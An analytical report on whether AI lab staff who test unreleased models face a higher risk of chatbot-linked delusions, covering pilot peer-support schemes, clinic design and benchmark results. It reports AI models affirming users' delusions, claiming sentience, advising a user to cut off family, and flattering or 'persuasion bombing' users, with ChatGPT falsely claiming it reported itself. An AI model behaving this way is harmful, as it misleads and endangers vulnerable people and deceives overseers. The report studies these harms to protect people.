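German pilots with an early drinking problem can step aside for 90 days on full pay, with weekly counselling and drug monitoring. About 80% return to safe flying at the end, according to an unpublished figure that a European expert gave Campion and colleagues. Pilots' colleagues are reportedly more willing to refer someone who drinks too much, because a referral doesn't end a career.

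In peer support schemes, pilots can talk in confidence to a trained colleague, who may suggest professional help. European rules now require these schemes. One of the oldest, AntiSkid, began in 1988 among Lufthansa pilots who were worried about colleagues' drinking. It now serves 13 airlines in Germany and mostly helps pilots with chronic conditions, anxiety or trauma.

In 2022, Australia went further and proposed letting pilots in mental distress keep their certificate, with conditions. A trusted peer would stay in touch with the pilot and consult a panel of aviation and mental health specialists about whether the pilot was fit to fly. The regulator would appoint the panel but otherwise get involved only if the pilot didn't follow the panel's directions.

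American reform has been slower. In April 2024 a committee of pilots, doctors, unions and officials gave the FAA 24 recommendations, including a way to disclose mental health conditions without punishment, wider peer support, and new rules on which talk therapy pilots must report. In September 2026 the Senate passed two bills, the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act and the Aviation Medication Transparency Act (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). Reuters describes their aim as early disclosure and treatment (*US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health*, 2026). Darragh (2026) writes in *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why* that both bills passed unanimously, and that pilots had learned from the system over decades that honesty could end their careers.

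These reforms show that many people in aviation now accept the argument about hiding, but they don't yet show that more pilots will come forward or that flying will become safer if they do.

### A confidential service for overseers

A lab could adapt these schemes without creating a medical certificate of its own. It would pay an outside clinic a flat annual fee, so that it couldn't tell from the invoices how many people had used the clinic. Overseers would contact the clinic directly, and managers would never see the appointments or the notes. This would also avoid some of the legal difficulty of an employer asking medical questions itself.

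The clinicians would need to understand the work. Campion and colleagues list a shortage of "pilot savvy" counsellors among the obstacles to good care, and the problem could be worse at an AI lab. A psychiatrist who had never heard of red-teaming might think a patient was paranoid for saying that a secret AI model had been trying to deceive them all week. The clinicians would also have to sign the lab's confidentiality agreement so that overseers could describe the conversations that were troubling them.

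Anyone the clinic advised to stop would get up to 90 days of leave on full pay, the same period as in the German scheme. The lab would record this as ordinary sick leave. Before the leave began, the overseer and the clinician would agree on a plan for returning, perhaps starting with work that involved no long conversations with a model. The overseer would keep their grade and salary, and the leave could not count against them in a performance review.

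Staff would also learn to recognise early trouble in themselves and each other, using much the same warning signs as a certification scheme. In UNLEASH's *AI psychosis* (2026), an article for human resources staff, Emily Rose McRae of the research firm Gartner similarly recommends that managers in ordinary workplaces learn to notice when employees treat an AI tool too much like a person or share paranoid or delusional ideas, and that they report this to human resources.

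Training people to notice warning signs in colleagues is sensible, but reporting those signs to human resources would recreate the pilots' problem, because staff would soon learn not to say anything odd near a manager. A worried colleague at a lab should speak to the person first, then to a trained peer or the clinic. The clinic could offer an appointment without telling the lab that anyone had raised a concern.

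The hardest part to write is the rule on when the clinic must tell the employer. It could require a clinician to act when an overseer's illness makes their access or authority a serious and immediate danger to other people, and the overseer refuses to give up that access. A second clinician would review the case the same day if there was time. The clinic would then tell one named person at the lab to suspend the overseer's access, without giving a diagnosis. Anyone using the service would see the rule in writing before their first appointment.

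Under this rule, an overseer who told the clinician that a model was conscious would face no consequences, but one who planned to copy the model's weights to set it free, and refused to hand over their credentials, would lose access within hours.

A less clear case would be an overseer who was plainly psychotic and due to approve a release the next morning, but had no wish to harm anyone. The clinician would first ask them to hand the decision to someone else. If they refused, the clinic should notify the lab, since a reckless release could hurt many people. A broader rule that covered any doubt about an overseer's judgement would catch more bad decisions, but fewer people would come to the clinic.

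### People who don't know they are ill

The comparison with pilots has a serious weakness. Depressed pilots who avoid doctors usually know that something is wrong, but people who are fully convinced of a delusion don't, so self-referral would fail for them even if it carried no penalty.

Confidential care might still work before a person is fully convinced. Allan Brooks had doubts from the start, and a friendly clinician who answered the phone that week might have helped him more than an annual exam. Colleagues and relatives could also call the clinic about someone who saw no need for help.

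Overseers also have less to lose than pilots. A pilot without a certificate can't fly for any airline, while an overseer who comes off model testing can usually do other work at the same company. But AI safety is a small field where people know each other, and a reputation for having "AI psychosis" could follow someone to their next job. Overseers would probably hide less than pilots do, but nobody has surveyed them.

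Confidential care therefore seems better than testing at reaching people with early doubts, but worse at reaching people who have none. Without the notification rule, it would do nothing about a dangerous overseer who had no doubts.

### How much depends on the model

The second objection to testing staff is that if a lab can build a model that doesn't feed delusions, it has less reason to search its workforce for people who might be vulnerable to them. Some models feed delusions much more than others.

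Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* used simulated users with symptoms of psychosis to test leading models in August 2025. The following month, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues published a larger comparison, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). They wrote 16 conversations of 12 messages each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half the conversations and only hints at them in the rest.

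They sent the messages to eight models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the replies. Each reply got two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the reply confirmed the delusion and one for how far it helped with a harmful request. GPT-4o-mini also counted how many times in each conversation the tested model urged the user to seek help, up to six.

| Model | Confirms delusion (0–2) | Enables harm (0–2) | Urges help (0–6) |
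|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

In about 40% of the conversations, the model never suggested getting help. Taken together, the models did significantly worse when the user only hinted at the danger. In April 2026, *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, repeated one of the hinting conversations with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke off and told the user to call a crisis line, while Gemini 3 in its fast mode went along with the story to the end. The article tried each model only once, so this is an anecdote, but it matches the earlier ranking.

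Twelve messages is very short compared with a real delusional spiral. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested what happens later in a conversation. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5. By the end, Lee believed he lived in a computer simulation and could edit reality, and the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious.

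The team then gave this conversation to five other models as though each had written the chatbot's half, and added a new message from Lee. In one message, Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, and in another, cutting off his family. The team also tested 12 of the 16 messages with only the first 50 turns, and again with no earlier conversation. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

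Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26 for risk and 2.41 for safety, and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12 and 2.35. The other three models did far worse. GPT-4o scored 1.51 for risk and 0.37 for safety, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.60 and 0.64, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.91 and 0.33. When Lee said he wanted to cut off his family, Grok told him to block their texts, change his phone number and move if he had to.

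The gap between the models widened as the conversation grew longer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all 116 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer, apparently because the longer conversation gave them more evidence that Lee was unwell. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that developers can prevent this kind of harm, and that other models should now meet the standard set by the two safer ones. They used only one simulated conversation and generated most replies only once, but the gap between the two groups of models is too large to dismiss easily.

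### Why one good score is not enough

A model can do well on one test and badly on another. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an imaginary user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who slowly became psychotic. Four trained raters judged when each model first recognised that the user might be ill.

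Four models never did, including Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the eight in London. The slower decline may have been harder to spot than a story that reached a dangerous plan in 12 messages. Using human raters instead of a model may also explain some of the difference.

GPT-5.1 Instant had identified the user's illness by day 21 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of illness on day 3 and told him to stop talking to it, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. A model this quick to flag symptoms would be tiresome for overseers, who often have good reason to write strange things to a chatbot.

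The most realistic test uses real conversations that went wrong. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, built it from the logs of 18 of the 19 people in the earlier study of delusional spirals, mostly conversations with GPT-4o. They cut the logs into 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. At each user message, they had a different model write the next reply, and GPT-5.1 checked that reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. They then returned to the original log for the next message, so the new model could not change the course of the conversation.

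| Model | Endorses delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 32.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
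| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

The percentages are high partly because the team picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour, so they don't show how often a model does these things in ordinary use. But the differences between models support the view that developers have made progress. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80, compared with one in three for GPT-4o.

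Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three measures in the table. GPT-5.4 also did worse in longer conversations. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies at first, and in 41.1% when the team added 350 earlier messages. That differs from what Nicholls and colleagues found with GPT-5.2, possibly because Lee's simulated decline was easier to recognise than real people's.

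The newest models in these studies date from spring 2026, and the labs have since replaced them. The later models may well be safer, but nobody appears to have published their scores on these tests.

### Models that only overseers use

The main reply to this second objection is that overseers often work with unreleased models whose faults nobody has fixed yet. Some researchers deliberately train a model to flatter or deceive people so they can study its behavior. An overseer might therefore spend the day with a model that would fail the same tests, even if every score above were perfect.

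*DelusionEval* gives some idea of how much the version matters. When Moore and colleagues retested GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, a category that combines four of the measures, compared with 86.2% in the original logs, which came mostly from GPT-4o. Some of that drop comes from choosing the worst stretches of the logs, but the researchers also suspect differences in the model's version, system prompt, and memory of earlier chats. An overseer's copy may differ from the public product in all three.

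A lab can partly address this by testing its internal versions too. A single run of the test cost Moore and colleagues between $34 and $228, depending on the model, so a lab could afford to test each new version before anyone has a long conversation with it, and post the result where testers will see it. Testers could then leave the worst versions to automated tests, or talk to them only in short sessions with a partner. For everyday work such as writing code or drafting reports, overseers could use the safest released model instead of the one they are studying.

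The score would only be a guide. Moore and colleagues warn that a model with good results may still not be clinically safe. Their test also covers users who are already in a delusional spiral, while an overseer may start out healthy.

Labs could also use safeguards that respond to the person typing. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in conversations with chatbots, found that such language escalated much less when the model adjusted its replies to signs of delusion in the user. A lab couldn't build this into the model under test without changing the behaviour it wanted to measure, but it could run a separate program that monitored the conversation and warned the tester privately. If the warnings also went to a manager, the program would become a staff test, and testers would have the same reason as pilots to hide what they were thinking.

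## Whether lab staff face a higher risk than other people

No study appears to have measured how often chatbot-linked delusions occur among AI lab staff, let alone among overseers. Any argument that overseers face a higher or lower risk than other people therefore has to rely on evidence about students, hospital patients, software developers and the general public.

### Why the rate is unknown

Researchers who collect cases of delusion linked to chatbots have mostly not recorded people's occupations. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that people sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected people and most of the rest from relatives and partners. The reports identify 47 people as employed and six as unemployed, and give no employment status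 for the other 132. The form for relatives asked for the person's age, country and choice of chatbot, but not their occupation.

Hospital research has the same gap. The final version of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), compares patients by age, sex, race, diagnosis and treatment history, but not by job. Vanderbilt is also in Nashville, far from the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its doctors probably see few overseers.

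None of the published clinical cases seems to involve an overseer, but there are too few cases for that to be reassuring. If 3,000 people in the United States oversee frontier models, they make up about one adult in 90,000. Even if they faced a hundred times the ordinary risk, the expected number of overseers among the 127 North American reports that Morrin and colleagues had would be only about 0.14.

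### Reasons to expect a higher risk

Overseers spend far more time with models than most people do, and some evidence suggests that frequent use is associated with psychotic symptoms. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) analysed 952 responses to their July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. Based on a questionnaire about early psychotic symptoms, 28% of respondents were in an elevated-risk group. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. The elevated-risk group was also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations on a typical day of use. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups.

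The survey can't show whether frequent use causes symptoms or people with symptoms use chatbots more often. It also distinguishes session lengths only at the lower end of the range relevant to lab staff. Its longest category was "more than 30 minutes", which a red-teamer could reach early in the workday.

How long people use chatbots may matter as well as how often. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, and notes that compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people can come first. In the Human Line Project reports that gave a figure, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months, and many overseers will stay in the job longer than that.

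Lost sleep appears in 15.7% of the same reports. The true share may be higher, since people wrote their own accounts and might not have thought to mention it. Long hours are common around AI companies, at least among people who direct coding agents. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said in January 2026 that he had stayed up for 19 hours and not slept until 5 a.m., according to Axios. The software developer Armin Ronacher described himself and others as addicted to coding with agents and barely sleeping. An overseer approaching a release date could easily keep similar hours, though neither man is an overseer or was describing a delusion.

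Social isolation was the most common outcome Morrin and colleagues recorded, in 56.8% of reports. The form for relatives asked about it directly, which probably raised the figure. Most of these people seem to have withdrawn from others as chatbot use took up more of their time. An overseer who works alone on a secret model is partly isolated from the start, at least in their work.

Overseers often work with versions that nobody has fixed yet, and weaker safeguards could make each hour of use riskier. DelusionEval scores varied so much between models that the risk may depend as much on the version as on the time spent with it. Unlike ordinary users of GPT-4o in 2025, however, overseers usually know that the version they are using is unfinished.

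The subject matter of some overseers' work may also raise their risk. Raters judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and 47 of those involved a belief that the AI was conscious, about three times as many as involved a scientific discovery. Some overseers are assigned to work on machine consciousness, a question most users come to by accident. *You're Not Crazy* also lists a willingness to suspend disbelief or deliberately indulge in speculative fantasy as a possible risk factor. Red-teamers do this as part of their job when they play a role to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody has tested whether it is dangerous to do so on purpose, with a stopping time and a report to write afterwards.

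Age could also raise the rate of psychosis among overseers, even without chatbots. First episodes of psychosis usually come in early adulthood, and the median age of the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis was 27.5. If overseers are younger than the average worker, a larger share of them will become psychotic in any given year whatever their job, so a fair comparison has to allow for age.

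### The case of Ms. A

Of the documented patients, Ms. A in *You're Not Crazy* has the background closest to an overseer's. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who believed that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had worked extensively with large language models in her studies and her job. She had never worked with chatbots, but her doctors say she had a firm understanding of how the technology works.

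Ms. A had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never been manic or psychotic. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the paper mentions no psychosis in the family.

She started using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it some mundane questions, but also used it to look for an AI copy of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier and whom she was still grieving. She thought he might have made one for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information, and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

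ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also gave her a long list of traces he had left online, and told her that she could use emerging "digital resurrection tools" to build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Staff withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. The diagnosis was unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder still a possibility.

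Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and told it to give her a form of therapy. OpenAI had by then moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first hospital stay, she lost sleep again while travelling by air. Her belief that she was in contact with her brother returned, and she also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine. She told her doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking" and that in future she would use ChatGPT only for work.

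Her case shows that someone can understand language models well and still develop a delusion about one. Her knowledge might have made the idea more believable, although her doctors don't suggest this. People can build a chatbot that imitates a dead man from his writing, and she was more likely than most to know that. Her delusion was that her brother had already made one of himself and was waiting for her.

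Still, Ms. A is a weaker precedent for overseers than she first appears. When she became ill, she knew how a model predicts text but had not spent months watching one flatter people. An experienced overseer has both kinds of knowledge.

A single case also can't show how much protection knowledge gives. To estimate that, researchers would have to know how many people with her training had used a chatbot after a sleepless night and stayed well. Her case can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the stimulant, the lost sleep and her grief, either. Her doctors concluded from the chat logs that ChatGPT had clearly helped form the first set of delusions. The second set arose largely without its encouragement, which they see as a reason to think its role might be more coincidental than causal.

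Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described her case, has pointed out that heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma told López González about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. Sarma's team and Stanford researchers planned to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. That study might help to show whether heavy use is a symptom or a cause, but it can't show how often overseers develop delusions, because everyone in it will already be a patient.

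### Reasons to expect a lower risk

Although technical knowledge didn't protect Ms. A, it may help many other people. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI, and those who scored lower said they would hand more of their written work to a chatbot.

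Tully and colleagues looked for the reason in two larger studies, each of about 1,000 people. People with lower scores were more likely to see AI as magical, and in the second study they also reported more awe at what it could do. Tully and colleagues compare AI to a conjuring trick, which loses its magic once the audience knows the method. Someone who knows that software can predict how funny a joke is by matching patterns need not suppose it has a sense of humour.

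If awe makes people more likely to treat a chatbot as a god, overseers should be less likely than the public to do so. But these studies did not measure delusions. The tests also covered general knowledge that most overseers would have on their first day, so they are weak evidence on whether expert knowledge protects people further. In one study, people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable. An overseer who understands how a model works might still feel some awe after watching it solve problems that no human expert could.

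*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates users who assume that the chatbot is impartial and users who know that it may flatter them. The informed users estimate both whether the claim under discussion is true and how often the chatbot is just flattering them. They fall into catastrophic spirals much less often than the others.

However, when the simulated chatbot could also invent facts and flattered users in 10% to 50% of its replies, informed users still spiralled significantly more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals became rarer again because the flattery was so obvious that users stopped believing the chatbot. Knowledge therefore seems to protect people least when a model flatters them only some of the time. Real overseers can measure a model's sycophancy with a separate test, whereas the simulated users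 had to guess at it from their own conversations.

Seeing models fail every day may also keep people sceptical. Aaron Levie made a similar argument when he wrote that chief executives were "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are so far from the detailed work. His example was someone who is delighted that a model has generated a contract but hasn't checked its terms. *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering* (Angelo, 2026) connects this with a survey by the AI company Rev in which heavy users ran into three times as many hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Levie advised executives to use AI much more, so that they would see its faults. This is reasonable advice for an overconfident manager, but it could harm someone in a delusional spiral like Allan Brooks, who used ChatGPT for 300 hours and took its failures for successes.

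Overseers also have colleagues who know that models make things up. If a tester told them that a model had discovered a new branch of physics, they would probably object quickly. This protection depends on the tester mentioning the idea, and people in a delusional spiral often hold back their ideas until they feel ready to share them.

Risk may also depend on what people use chatbots for. In Buck and Maheux's survey, psychotic symptoms had a correlation of 0.33 with using chatbots for emotional support, but only 0.15 with using them to automate tasks and 0.14 with using them to learn. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) This is encouraging, because overseers mostly use models for tasks. But 30 of the 185 Human Line Project reports gave work or education as a reason for using the chatbot, so using one for work doesn't guarantee safety. The distinction between emotional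 and task use is also unclear for an overseer whose task is to talk to a model about its feelings.

Finally, the healthy worker effect tends to lower the rate of illness among overseers. People who are seriously ill are less likely to get or keep a job, so workers are on average healthier than the public. Seven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis had schizophrenia. Schizophrenia often makes demanding work difficult, so overseers with an established case are probably rare.

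Selection in hiring does much less to prevent a first episode, because recruiters have no warning signs to notice. Ms. A held a demanding job until she became ill. Labs may also select for some traits that raise the risk, if they prefer people who will work through the night or pursue a strange idea further than others would.

The balance of protections and hazards probably differs by job. An evaluator who runs automated tests and works regular hours has most of the protections and few of the hazards, and may be at lower risk than an ordinary heavy user. For a red-teamer or character researcher who has long, open-ended and secret conversations with an unfinished model, the secrecy weakens the protection that colleagues provide, and the work may no longer be a simple task. The remaining protections are technical knowledge and good health at the time of hiring, and Ms. A's technical knowledge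 did not keep her safe. This smaller group plausibly faces a higher risk, though nobody can yet say how much higher.

### Lemoine, Lewis and Karpathy

The cases of three well-known people with links to the AI industry are not good evidence that insiders are vulnerable.

Blake Lemoine is the only one of the three who was testing an unreleased model at the time. As an engineer at Google, he checked whether a chatbot called LaMDA used discriminatory or hateful language. In 2022 he said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient and published conversations in which it described itself as a person. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

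A belief that a model is conscious can be wrong without being a delusion. A delusion persists despite conflicting evidence, and no agreed test of machine consciousness could supply that evidence. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether models can be conscious, and Anthropic has commissioned outside work on the welfare of its models. By contrast, if someone believes that a model is sending them secret messages through the radio, others can check the claim. Lemoine's public statements are evidence of what he believed about LaMDA, but they are not evidence about his health.

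Researchers counting cases among overseers should distinguish delusions from other beliefs in AI consciousness. If they treated every such belief as a symptom, they would misclassify many lab staff whose job is to take the question seriously. The distinction can be difficult to make, since even the clinically experienced raters who read the Human Line Project reports agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions.

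Geoff Lewis is a venture capitalist whose firm, Bedrock, has invested in OpenAI. Wilkins (2025) reports in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* that Lewis posted in July 2025 that he had used ChatGPT to uncover a "non-government agency" that had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12. The posts worried others in the industry, and one software engineer urged Lewis's friends and family to check on him. Lewis did not respond to a request for comment. Nobody can diagnose a person from a few posts, and an investor in an AI company doesn't necessarily use its models more than the company's customers do.

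Andrej Karpathy used the word "psychosis" loosely about himself. He was an independent researcher when he said on a podcast in March 2026 that he was in a "state of psychosis of trying to figure out what's possible". *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that he felt nervous about not being at the forefront. He also spoke of a "claw psychosis" in January, when he was connecting an AI agent to the lights, heating and security cameras in his home. The agent did run the house, so what he described involved no false belief. His 16-hour days are evidence of how much time enthusiasts spend with AI, but not of mental illness.

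### When a model argues back

Even an overseer with no risk of delusion could lose an argument with a model. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Dylan Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

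Many of the consultants questioned GPT-4's suggestions. It first gave more statistics to support its original answer. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept the same conclusion. After that it used a wider range of tactics, including displays of careful calculation and talk of what "we" had worked out together.

The study concerns persuasion rather than delusion. In one respect the consultants' experience was the opposite of a delusional spiral, because GPT-4 defended its own idea, whereas ChatGPT expanded on Brooks's. The study is therefore relevant to the risk that a mentally healthy overseer will misjudge a model. Overseers may face this kind of resistance more than anyone else, because they spend much of their time challenging a model's answers. Steven Adler met some of this resistance when ChatGPT insisted that it had reported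 itself, which made him doubt what he knew from four years at OpenAI.

It is less clear how often people give way. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says that a user may be persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output, but Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants dropped a sound objection. Downes, a critic of the study, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The second point is more damaging because, if several of the brands were reasonable choices, a consultant who accepted GPT-4's recommendation had not necessarily been fooled.

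The researchers advise people to check a model's claims outside the chat and to have other models criticise its output. Overseers are better equipped to do this than most consultants because they already work with automated graders and second reviewers. But a model's account of its own motives is harder to check than a sales figure, because there may be no outside record to compare it with.

### A study that could settle the question

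Shah and Morrin call for long-term population studies of how chatbots affect mental health. A version for overseers would compare new overseers at several labs and outside evaluators with people of similar age at the same organisations who work equally long hours but seldom have open-ended conversations with a model. It would follow both groups from before they started their jobs.

At the start, the researchers would record each person's psychiatric and family history, sleep, use of stimulants and other drugs, and use of chatbots at home. They could then use the labs' systems to track the hours each overseer spent with each version of a model, without reading any conversations. The risk seems to build up over time, so one interview at the end would not be enough. Participants could answer a few questions every two weeks about sleep, isolation and unusual beliefs, and see a clinician every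 six months. The clinician would not know which group each participant was in.

An independent university would have to hold the answers participants gave in a study of this risk, or overseers would hide their symptoms as pilots do. Researchers would also have to keep following people who left, because if those who became ill tended to resign and lost touch, the study would underestimate the job's risk.

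The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose that one person in 10,000 in the comparison group develops a chatbot-linked psychosis each year, the rate Scott Alexander estimated from his readers. The table shows how large each group must be for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a higher rate among overseers at the usual 5% significance level. The totals are in person-years (one person followed for one year). The last column assumes 3,000 overseers take part.

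| True rate among overseers | Person-years needed in each group | Expected cases (overseers, comparison group) | Time needed with 3,000 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | About 235,000 | 47, 24 | 78 years |
| Five times as high | About 29,000 | 15, 3 | 10 years |
| Ten times as high | About 11,000 | 11, 1 | Under 4 years |

A study of psychosis itself could therefore detect a tenfold increase in risk within a few years if nearly every lab took part, but there are too few overseers for it ever to detect a doubling.

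A study of milder outcomes could be much smaller. If 2% of the comparison group and 4% of overseers developed a serious false belief within a year, about 1,140 people in each group would be enough. About 400 in each would be enough to detect a small difference in average symptom scores (a fifth of a standard deviation). Buck and Maheux found a gap more than twice that size between people who used chatbots several times a day and everyone else. A couple of large labs could run such a study in two years. Higher scores among overseers would not prove that more of them would become psychotic, but equal scores would be evidence against a large increase in risk.

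The researchers could also test the overseers' judgement by asking reviewers who had never used the model to check a sample of the overseers' conclusions against the transcripts. If the conclusions became less accurate as the overseers spent more hours with the model, but their symptom scores did not change, the labs would know that the problem was persuasion or fatigue rather than illness.

A lab that already rotates its staff could randomly choose who works with the model first. Suppose symptoms then rose during months of heavy contact and fell during months away. Because the order was random, it would be hard to argue that the overseers were using the model more because they were already becoming ill.

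## Whether a test could identify the people at risk

To screen its overseers, a lab would need a test that predicts how a healthy person will react to months of conversation with a model. Most psychiatric tests do the easier job of detecting an illness, or the early symptoms of one, that a person already has. No published test appears to predict who will develop a chatbot-linked delusion. The condition may also be so rare that most people flagged by even a good test would never develop it.

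### Predicting a reaction

Nobody knows exactly what such a test should measure. *Characterizing the spiral* describes how a user and a chatbot can build up a delusion together, but notes that this process doesn't explain why only a minority of users develop one.

Screening employees for psychiatric history would miss most cases. Morrin and colleagues found a previous mental illness in 32.4% of their 185 reports of harm, and previous psychosis in only 5.9%. The true share with a history may be somewhat higher, since relatives don't always know about an earlier illness.

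Armies have long tested people before exposing them to danger, with mostly discouraging results. Rona, Hooper and colleagues (2006), in *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war*, report that the United States rejected large numbers of recruits as psychologically vulnerable during the Second World War. Soldiers still broke down at least as often as in the First World War, and the programme ended after General George Marshall became alarmed at how many men the army was losing. Some of the rejected men enlisted later, and although they failed more often than other soldiers, nearly all performed satisfactorily.

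Rona and colleagues then ran a modern version of the experiment. In 2002, shortly before preparations for the Iraq war began, members of the British armed forces filled in a mental health questionnaire. Two to three years later, 1,885 of them answered the same questions again. The first questionnaire had flagged only 24% of the people who now had probable PTSD. Of the 669 who had served in Iraq, 14 had probable PTSD at follow-up, and the first questionnaire had flagged one of them.

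Although the study was about PTSD from war rather than delusions from chatbot use, it had the design a lab would need. The researchers tested people before the exposure and then checked who became ill. Rona and colleagues point out that personal vulnerability usually has a small effect on PTSD compared with how someone responds to the traumatic event. If delusional spirals also depend mainly on what happens during the exposure, no test beforehand will predict them well.

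### Questionnaires and interviews

Psychiatrists have tools for finding people at "clinical high risk" of psychosis, who typically have mild or brief symptoms that may get worse. Two figures describe how accurate these tools are. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

The PQ-16, a short form of the Prodromal Questionnaire, has 16 true-or-false statements. Nine concern hallucinations and odd perceptions, five concern paranoia and unusual ideas, and two concern symptoms such as loss of motivation. In a Dutch study of 420 young adults seeking mental health care, it had a sensitivity and a specificity of 87%.

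It did much worse among people who had not asked for help. In *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis*, Loch, Ara and colleagues (2025) tested it on 218 residents of São Paulo and found a specificity of only 54%. They warn against applying that figure to the general population, because they had deliberately invited mostly people with high scores. *Cortical Complexity in People at Ultra-High-Risk for Psychosis Moderated by Childhood Trauma* gives a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 73% for Chinese college students, at a stricter cut-off than the Dutch study used.

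These studies compared the PQ-16 with a longer clinical interview, but did not follow people to see who became psychotic. Oliver, Arribas and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic accuracy and clinical utility of psychometric instruments*, pooled studies that followed people for an average of 34 months. The interviews flagged 93% of the people who later became psychotic, but also 42% of those who did not. Almost everyone in the pooled studies had come to a specialist service. The researchers found only one study of a non-clinical group, with 52 people.

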